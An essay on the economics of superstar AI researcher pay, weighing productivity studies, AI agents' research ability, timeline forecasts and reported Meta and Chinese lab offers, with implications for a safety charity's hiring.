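Budgets have also grown quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at $9 billion for 2025. Epoch AI also reports that Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on all computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for answering customers' requests. But if only a quarter goes to research, the same 1% edge at Anthropic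 is now worth $100 million a year, more than twice as much as in 2025.

### Can several good researchers replace a star?

Cheaper researchers could still undercut a star researcher if enough of them could do the same work. One way to think about whether they could is the model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the model, ideas in AI research are like apples on a tree. Researchers search independently, and finding an apple takes longer when fewer are left. After effort x, the share of apples left is e^(−rx), where r is the rate at which researchers find them.

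Suppose there are 100 apples and ten equally good researchers, each of whom picks a fifth of the apples that remain. The first picks 20 in a year, the second adds 16, the third about 13, and the tenth fewer than 3. As Epoch AI acknowledges, a lab that already has many superstars may likewise gain little from another, so it may not pay that much for one.

In the formula, r and x matter only through their product, so a researcher who finds apples twice as fast does exactly the work of two ordinary ones. Rosen's second condition then fails, and no lab should pay the faster researcher more than twice an ordinary researcher's pay. Cunningham and Shetty built their model to compare people with AI agents, which can pick only the apples below a certain height, no matter how many agents a lab runs. But if human researchers also differ in how high they can reach, a lab can't replace one who reaches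 the top branches by hiring ten who don't.

Whether extra researchers add little also depends on how the lab measures improvement. Suppose the apples left on the tree represent avoidable cost in training an AI model. The first researcher cuts that cost from 100 to 80, and a much later one cuts it from 10 to 8. The second cut is smaller in absolute terms, but each lets the lab train 25% more on the same budget. In the model, human effort always brings the same percentage improvement, so a lab that cares about percentage gains has reason to keep hiring.

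The model leaves out coordination between researchers and limits on computing power. Researchers can agree to search different branches, which makes a large team more useful than the formula implies. But they also need scarce computing power to test their ideas, which makes a large team less useful and good judgement more valuable.

### What a pay gap reveals about ability

Labs pay top researchers partly for what they know and how well they manage, as well as for their research ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run. Since OpenAI spent most of its $5 billion finding out what works, a competitor who learned this could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Someone who remembers which ideas failed might be worth tens of millions of dollars to a rival, even if they never have another good idea. Many top researchers also run teams. Noam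 Brown, whom Epoch AI uses as its example of a star researcher, recently described himself as a "manager at OpenAI". A manager who makes 50 people 10% more productive adds as much as five more people.

Labs may also be overpaying. Epoch AI raises the possibility that they misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters. A few overpaying labs could be enough to raise everyone's pay. In Gabaix and Landier's model of executive pay, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, all executives' pay doubles. If a tenth decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%.

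Employers in other superstar markets misjudge talent. Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, studied four decades of performance records from one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced people employers hired had performed worse than the average recent novice.

Epoch AI suggests that a superstar may be paid roughly a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. The gap in ability could be much smaller than that, or just as large. If good research takes several skills that multiply one another, a person who is twice as good at each of five skills is 32 times as good overall. Pay alone doesn't show how large the gap in ability is, because a 1% edge at a big enough lab and an enormous edge at a small one can lead to the same salary. Telling these cases apart would take evidence about the work itself, and Epoch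 AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality. Existing tests use small, isolated tasks, not projects with millions of lines of code.

### What the effect means for a nonprofit

A charity has far less computing than a frontier lab. If its researcher directs $5 million of computing, a 1% edge is worth $50,000 a year, a thousandth of what it was worth to OpenAI in 2024. If Gabaix and Landier's equation held for researchers, an employer a thousandth the size of another would pay a tenth as much and hire a lower-ranked researcher. By this reasoning, a charity that matches a frontier lab's pay is paying for ability it doesn't have the budget to use.

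But a charity can give its results away. Muon, a method for training models faster, came from a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Muon cut the record by 21% in October 2024, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted it, according to Cunningham and Shetty. A published safety result could spread the same way. If five labs each spend $100 million a year on safety work and the result makes that work 1% more effective, it is worth $5 million a year, a hundred times as much as the same improvement inside the charity. However, labs had an obvious reason to adopt Muon because it saved them money. They may ignore a free safety method if it slows their products down.

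Publication gives the charity a reason to fund safety research, but not necessarily to pay for a star. A less famous team funded with the same money could publish too, and its results would reach the same five labs. The size of the audience is therefore the same for both, just as the stakes were the same when the money would go to AI either way. The choice then depends on Rosen's second condition, whether the team could have found what the star found.

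A researcher's value to the world also depends on how much sooner they make a discovery than someone else would have. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people can't name the runner-up. Being slightly faster is worth a great deal to the winner of a race, but the world gains much less when a discovery arrives slightly sooner. If another group would have published the same safety result six months later, the charity's star has brought the benefit forward by six months. A star who finds something nobody else would have found for a decade is worth far more, even at a charity with hardly any computers.

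A small employer can also substitute extra experiments for a better researcher more easily than a large one can. For a lab with $5 billion of computing, the extra $29 million that a superstar costs would buy less than 1% more experiments. But suppose a charity spends $5 million a year on ten experiments, and a superstar would cost it another $5 million. It could spend that second $5 million on ten more experiments instead. If those were as informative as the first ten, a very good researcher, who learns from two experiments in ten, would get four insights from all twenty, while the superstar would get three from the original ten.

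## How much individual researchers differ, and whether AI is changing that

The example of a superstar who has three insights for every two from a very good researcher assumes a 50% advantage that nobody measured. Studies of real scientists show how unequal their output is, and a few show what happens after the sudden loss of a leading scientist.

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of 6,891 chemists and 1,325 physicists. About 60% had published only once. For every 100 people with one publication, roughly 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. In general, the number of people with n publications is proportional to 1/n², a pattern librarians call Lotka's law.

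In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, found that some laboratory scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. Most were bunched near the bottom and a few were far above, in a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of their output followed a bell curve. To explain this, Shockley argued that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. He argued that these abilities multiply, because someone who completely lacks one publishes nothing, however good they are at the rest.

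Suppose 256 researchers each have an even chance of being ordinary (1) or strong (1.5) at each of the eight skills. The table shows how many researchers to expect at each level, and what they would produce if skills added up or multiplied.

| Strong skills | Researchers out of 256 | Output if skills add | Output if skills multiply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 8 | 11.5 | 17.1 |
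| 4 | 70 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

If a researcher's output is the product of their skills, the best researcher produces 26 times as much as the worst and five times as much as a typical one. But the best produces only 50% more than each of the eight runners-up, one of whom an employer could hire instead. The employer's gain from hiring the best researcher depends on this smaller gap, whereas the ratios people quote about genius usually compare the top with the middle or the bottom.

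Shockley also found that researchers had to increase their output by 30–50% to get a 10% raise. He thought this might explain why government laboratories, where top salaries were low, kept so few highly creative people. This is an early version of the case for star salaries, but it relies on counting papers, which gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery.

### The "10x engineer"

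People often claim that the best software engineers do ten times as much as their colleagues. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, call this "a legend as old as the software industry". The source usually cited is a 1968 study by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant, which tested whether programmers work faster at a live terminal than when they hand in a job and wait for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, and the differences between people were much larger than the difference between the two methods. On one program, the slowest person took 170 hours to remove the errors and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1.

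That ratio is a poor measure of ability. It compares only the worst result with the best, so one person's terrible week can determine it. It also combines results from people who worked under different conditions and in different programming languages. Lutz Prechelt reanalysed the experiment in 1999 along with data from 61 others, and found that the slower half of programmers typically took about twice as long as the faster half.

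These experiments are probably weak evidence about star researchers anyway. The programmers had a fixed problem and a few days to solve it. A researcher's largest advantage may be in choosing which problem to work on, which timed programming tests don't measure.

### When a star disappears

Publication counts can't show how much a scientist adds, because someone else might have made the same discoveries. Several economists have estimated this more closely by studying scientists who left their fields for reasons unconnected with their work.

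*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared 5,267 of their co-authors with the co-authors of similar stars who lived. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5–8% and stayed down. Each star had an average of 47 co-authors in the study, so the loss equaled the entire output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own work. Output fell most among co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's. Physical closeness to the star mattered less, which suggests that the co-authors were missing the star's ideas rather than company.

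The same deaths helped some other scientists. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the research areas of 452 stars who died early. Collaborators published much less in those areas afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Many of these scientists were new to the area, and their extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Within about five years, the extra papers had made up for the collaborators' lost output. Some outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter the field while the star dominated it.

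A star can be very valuable to close colleagues and much less valuable to the field, where others eventually do comparable work. But they may not do it soon enough. Five years, though short in the history of biology, is too long for someone who expects transformative AI in two years.

Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933. They included some of the best in the world, and the University of Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others none, so Waldinger could compare what happened to them afterward. The results of his three papers look contradictory at first.

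- In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs were no less productive after their colleagues left, even when those colleagues were outstanding.
- In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics suffered. A rise of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points.
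- In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he compared the dismissals with Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, against 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, while the ones that lost scientists were still behind decades later. Losing stars did the most damage.

The results are consistent with each other if, when a star leaves, the department mainly loses the star's own work and the people the star would have trained or attracted, while established colleagues work much as before. These colleagues may also have relied on collaborators elsewhere, as the co-authors in the life sciences did.

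In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied how the dismissals affected invention in the United States. US patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where émigrés worked. Most of the increase came from new inventors entering those fields, not from established ones inventing more. This supports Chris Nicholson's remark in 2018 that an employer who hires a star also hires everyone the star attracts, although the new inventors were spread across the country and didn't all join the émigrés' employers.

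The studies of deaths and dismissals measure the difference between having a scientist and not having them. But if a charity recruits a star who would otherwise do similar safety work at a frontier lab, the world gains only the smaller difference between what the researcher would achieve in the two jobs.

### Do large teams make individuals less important?

Sanders and Schneier argue that science is "a team sport" and that companies overrate lone geniuses. They cite Larivière and others (2015), who found that papers from larger collaborations had more impact throughout the period from 1900 to 2011, even excluding self-citations. Aksnes and Aagaard (2021) found that the most influential papers of highly cited scientists tend to have many authors. Li and others (2020) found that Nobel laureates have worked in steadily larger teams.

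This is good evidence against the idea that great scientists work alone, but weaker evidence that individuals are interchangeable. Promising projects and excellent scientists attract collaborators, so a large team may be a sign of a good idea rather than its cause. A paper's impact also differs from its impact per person. If ten people write a paper that gets twice the citations of a paper by one person, each of the ten has produced a fifth as much as that person, by this crude measure. Li and colleagues also found that future laureates published unusually influential work from the start of their careers, as one would expect if individuals differ a lot.

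In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones scored individual scientists and inventors by comparing the impact of their work alone and with different partners, using data on 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Teams had more impact than individuals, but a team's impact was closer to the usual level of its weaker members than to that of its stronger ones. The best simple predictor of a team's impact was the harmonic mean of its members' scores, an average that low values pull down sharply. It is about 1.8 for two people who score 10 and 1 (2 divided by (1/10 + 1/1)), and 4 for two people who each score 4.

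A charity that spends nearly all its salary budget on one star and fills the other posts cheaply could therefore do worse than one that hires several good researchers. Stars may put less effort into papers with weaker colleagues, which would explain some of the pattern and make the harmonic mean underestimate how well a star's main project would do. Still, the finding weakens the case for a single expensive hire more than the growth of teams does, because most charities can't surround a star with other excellent people as a frontier lab can.

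### Recognising a star before hiring one

An employer pays for future work, but nearly all of these studies identify stars by their past work. A researcher's past and future success can differ a great deal, because luck affects which projects succeed.

In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in their career. They could explain the careers in their data by multiplying a lasting quality of the scientist, which they called Q, by luck, which varied from paper to paper. They needed about 20 papers to estimate Q well. An employer can therefore learn much more from an established researcher's record than from one brilliant paper by someone who has just finished a doctorate.

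Suppose luck accounts for half the variation in the logarithm of past output. A researcher whose record is ten times the median will then typically have an underlying ability of about √10, or 3.2, times the median. A charity that expects this researcher to do as well in the next few years as in the last few will therefore overpay.

Experts have some ability to judge research before anyone does it. Anthropic asked researchers to score research proposals for a test of AI models' judgement. When two researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, they agreed on which was better 83% of the time, while chance would produce 50%. However, that figure covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, and experts can agree and still be wrong.

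Shockley was very good at spotting talent. When he started a semiconductor company in 1956, his recruits included Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who later founded Intel. Eight of the recruits, including Noyce and Moore, resigned the next year, largely because of how he managed them, so he got hardly anything from them.

### What AI agents can do in research

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work that used to set productive researchers apart. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

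Researchers call the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the parts of this skill that come after choosing a problem. It gave eight AI research problems to 20 models and 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each participant proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. A participant who reached the best expert's score with half as much computing counted as having twice that expert's taste.

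The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores had doubled about every three months. At a lab short of computing power, an advantage that size would be worth far more than the 1% edge that could explain a superstar's salary.

The test made the task easier for the models by giving them a quick and reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The best experts began by checking how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely checked this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for experiments with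 an element that was new to the literature. They found none in the models' work or in the experts' final entries, so the problems may not have required invention.

In research that is harder to score, people still seem to be better at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an Economist article on a similar comparison in economics, where AI-written papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research that was less novel than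 human work and still needed human guidance.

METR's November 2026 tests of AI models included work that depends on judgement, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are catching up on this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

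*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose research using only the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This benchmark of originality deserves less weight because a model that had a better idea than any published that year would also have scored badly.

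### Why agents could make good judgement more valuable

Epoch AI expects people with deep research intuition and years of experience managing research to benefit most as their work shifts towards directing agents. It suggests $100 million a year might not be enough to hire a superstar.

A small change to Shockley's model shows how this could happen. Suppose that output equals judgement multiplied by execution. A star has judgement of 1.5 and execution of 2, and an ordinary researcher has 1 for both, so the star produces 3 and the ordinary researcher 1. If AI agents raise execution to 10 for both, the star produces 15 and the ordinary researcher 10. The star now produces 1.5 times as much as the ordinary researcher, down from three times, but the gap between their outputs has grown from 2 to 5. If each unit of output is still worth the same, the most an employer should pay extra for the star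 has more than doubled.

In the same example, if the star's only advantage had been faster execution, both researchers would now produce 10 and the premium would disappear. A researcher's famous record from before 2025 may partly reflect skill at writing code and running experiments, which an employer can now get from an AI agent for very little money.

Better tools can already matter as much as a large difference between people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Researchers with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and didn't establish whether the best researchers gained more or less than the others.

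There is little evidence on whether AI is changing how much researchers differ. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice customer-support workers by about a third and hardly helped the most skilled. A 2024 paper about a materials laboratory was the best-known evidence that AI helps the most skilled scientists more, but MIT said the next year that it had no confidence in the data, so the paper can't be relied on.

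Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Over 250 working days that would come to $5.75 million, so someone who used the agents 10% better than the next-best person would add $575,000 in value a year. Charities have less to spend, but agents have made experiments cheaper for them too. At $282 an attempt, $1 million would pay for about 3,500 attempts like those in TasteVal, and someone has to decide which ones are worth making.

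### Why the premium may not last

If AI learns to choose problems as well as the best people do, the advantage that justifies a star researcher's pay could disappear within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

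Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had forecast a much later date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change their minds. By their summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

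The forecast moved this far because of one report, so it could move back. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Some of the extrapolations also depend on what staff say about their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that agents do much worse on real work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, the task length projected from METR's benchmark is 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which is impressive but far from replacing the person who decides what to research. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt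 the early dates, but a weaker reason to expect star researchers to keep their pay premium for a decade, given how quickly models have improved at designing experiments.

A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, wouldn't immediately make human researchers worthless. The definition compares AI without people to people without AI, and a lab could still do better with both. In safety research, someone may also need to check whether the AI's work is sound. Models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so human judgement could stay scarce for longer in safety than in work such as making a training script faster.

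For a charity, uncertainty about how soon AI could replace a researcher matters most in long contracts. Suppose a star researcher is worth $2 million a year more than the runner-up. That advantage is worth $10 million over five years, but only $2 million if AI can replace the star after one year. A charity that had guaranteed a $10 million premium in advance would then have overpaid by $8 million. It can avoid much of this risk by offering the premium one year at a time, though a candidate who also expects to be replaceable soon will want the money up front.

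Short timelines strengthen the case for paying a star more only if the alternatives take longer to get going. Some people argue that if only two years remain, the best researchers are needed now at any price, but urgency makes other researchers' work more pressing too, just as higher stakes do. In the earlier example, $5 million spent on a junior team achieved as much as the star. Suppose that figure assumed ten years of work, with the team training for the first year while the star started at once. If only two years remain, the team spends half its time training instead of a tenth, and the charity would need $9 million to match the star. AI agents need no such year of training, so if they could do the junior team's work, the most worth paying for the star might not rise at all.

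## What companies pay, and who gains from it

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering some AI researchers more than most companies pay their chief executives. After its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception that spring, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, set up a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He listed the people he wanted and visited some of them at home, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) put the largest offers at $300 million over four years. The median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year.

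### Three reported offers

Matt Deitke was 24 and had co-founded a startup when Meta recruited him. The New York Times reported a deal worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*. That averages $62.5 million a year, or about 156 times the median. Money may not have been his only reason, since he called Meta's new lab "the most exciting bet" he had seen in technology, according to GeekWire's *Meta snags Seattle startup co-founder for Zuckerberg's elite superintelligence team*.

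Meta reportedly gave Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's AI models, a pay package worth more than $200 million over several years. That was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* reports that the full amount depended on Pang reaching milestones.

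The most famous figure is also the most doubtful. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down and then joined Meta a few months later, so the figure is weak evidence of what Meta ended up paying him.

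Meta also disputed Sam Altman's claim, made on a podcast, that it had offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of about $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who reportedly got such a bonus for leaving OpenAI's Zurich office, called the story "fake news". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Meta was paying a premium for only a small number of leadership roles. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, since large offers made the staff who stayed look loyal, and Meta had a reason to play the sums down to employees on ordinary pay. Both sides could be partly right, because a package made up mostly of stock earned over several years can be enormous without anyone getting $100 million on the first day. The reported totals are best read as what a recruit could earn if they stayed and hit their targets, and if Meta's share price held up.

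### OpenAI and China

OpenAI paid its staff an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to financial projections that Quartz described. That average includes employees who do no research. The total for about 4,000 employees was some $6 billion, roughly half of the company's revenue. In 2016, when OpenAI was a charity, its entire spending would have paid for seven grants of the average 2025 size.

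Employees have already sold some of this stock for cash. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese column on what drives AI pay, reports that more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 people received about a third of the money.

In China, pay at the very top is lower, but it has risen quickly at every level. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* gives figures from headhunters, recruiters and researchers, most of them anonymous. The dollar amounts below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

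| Who | Pay | How many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most sought-after researchers | over 100 million yuan a year ($14 million) | a few at each company |
| Researchers well known in the industry | over 10 million yuan a year ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| The best new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more ($700,000) | dozens at each large company |
| Ordinary AI researchers | 2–3 million yuan a year ($290,000–$430,000) | the largest group |
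| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day ($710–$860) | not given |

Two years earlier, a doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month, which the best-paid interns now make in two days. These packages also include stock. One graduate who joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said a package of 6 million yuan included cash, a bonus, options and shares in the company's AI business.

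### What Meta got for its money

Meta's models improved a lot after the hiring spree. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 52 on an index that combines several tests of AI models. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Later versions scored 53 in July, 57 in August and 61 in September, when Meta matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead with 66, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*.

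On September 8 Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent built on these models (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). By late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, and Zuckerberg was calling a newer model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model" (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Ten million is a good start for a new product but less than 0.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day.

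Nobody can tell how much Meta's most expensive recruits helped it catch up. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, and a few dozen less famous researchers with the same chips might have caught up too, perhaps more slowly. Catching up is worth a lot to Meta, but the public gained less, because anyone who wanted a model as good as Muse Spark 1.3 could already use a rival's.

Several of the recruits left quickly. Ethan Knight quit the core research team within weeks, and two other researchers left the wider unit at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Pang went to OpenAI after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. He probably gave up most of his package, because it ran over several years and depended on milestones. *AI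 researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said that Tulloch waited for the Muse launch and then prepared to leave. Meta kept hiring, and in August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and then returned to OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

Two data companies counted the researchers joining and leaving Meta and got different results. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's finding that in 2025 Meta hired three researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic 22. People in AI, which uses LinkedIn profiles, counted only research scientists and found that Meta gained 778 and lost 785 in the 12 months to August 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning.

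Both counts could be right. Zeki's covers the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring fastest, and the later one misses much of that period. Some of the 785 may not have chosen to leave, since Meta's workforce shrank by 15% in the year to September 2026. But neither count suggests that paying the most made Meta the best at keeping people. Anthropic did much better at this, though one of its founders publicly refused to match Meta's offers. Its staff hold shares that may soon trade on the stock market, however, so its success doesn't show that money is unimportant.

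Google paid even more, over $2 billion, to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and part of the team at his startup, Character.AI. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

### Why a company may be right to pay so much

Mistakes in large training runs are expensive. Wallstreetcn reports that a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more than 100 million, far more than a typical researcher's pay. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on each run. If a researcher's judgement prevents one more failure a year than the next-best candidate's would, the lab saves $50 million.

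When a company hires a researcher from a rival, it also buys knowledge of how that rival works. Chinese researchers call this a "recipe", and it includes how large to make a model, what mix of data to train it on and which tricks help. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that handle images as well as text, for more than 10 million yuan a year. Wallstreetcn credits him with a rapid breakthrough at ByteDance that became the basis of Seedance, the company's popular video generator. According to one headhunter, only about 200 people in China can lead the initial training of a large model.

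Some companies try to get recipes without hiring anyone. Wallstreetcn reports that candidates sometimes describe their team's methods in job interviews. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from applicants, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Companies also pay to keep researchers away from competitors. If hiring someone would raise a lab's profits by $30 million, and losing them to a rival would cut those profits by $20 million, the lab should be willing to pay up to $50 million. Avoiding the loss from a rival's hire may explain most of the premium paid to top researchers.

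An employee of one large Chinese company described the most extreme version of this strategy. The company lists the ten most important people at a competitor, such as ByteDance's AI division, and offers them jobs. If they refuse, it encourages them to found startups and helps them find investors. The company has no use for the startups, but it gains because its competitor loses those ten people. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability on its most important topics, so that one can carry on if a rival hires the other.

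Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in 2025 that Meta was making huge offers and said they were cheap compared with the value the companies create. If Mann is right, companies can afford these sums, but they may not need to pay them. Some of the value a hire brings to one company also comes out of another's profits.

Some defend high pay as small compared with spending on hardware. This defence is weaker because a company could defend almost any purchase that way. *Big AI Lures Talent* asks why companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres shouldn't spend a small percentage of that on salaries. Deitke's reported pay would be less than 0.04% of Meta's costs in the third quarter of 2026, even with a large legal settlement excluded from those costs. But spending on data centres justifies the salary only if the researcher makes them more productive.

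### How much of the gain comes from rivals

Suppose two labs, A and B, share a market worth $10 billion a year in profit. One researcher would do the same work at either lab, and the lab that employs them gets 51% of the market. Hiring the researcher rather than losing them to the other lab is therefore worth $200 million a year to each lab. The table compares the results if both labs offer an ordinary salary and if both bid the full $200 million a year. In both cases the researcher chooses Lab A.

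| | Both offer $1 million | Both bid up to $200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's pay | $1 million | $200 million |
| Lab A's profit | $5.099 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Lab B's profit | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Research done | the same | the same |

The bidding only moves $199 million from Lab A's owners to the researcher. Lab A wins but ends up with the same profit as Lab B. It can't safely stop bidding, because then Lab B would hire the researcher for slightly more than $1 million and take the extra market share. Quartz compares the competition for AI staff to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The labs would all save money if they agreed to cap pay, but competition law generally forbids such agreements. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies that had agreed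 not to recruit one another's staff.

In this example the researcher is worth $200 million a year to each lab, but society gains nothing when they choose one lab over the other. Economists call these two amounts the private value and the social value of the hire. They can also be very different in other industries, such as high-frequency trading, where traders use computers to buy and sell shares within a fraction of a second of any news. Around 2010 a company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip for a signal by about three milliseconds. A trader with the faster connection could make millions by buying from slower traders at prices that were already out of date. The public got share prices that were correct a few milliseconds earlier, which helps almost nobody.

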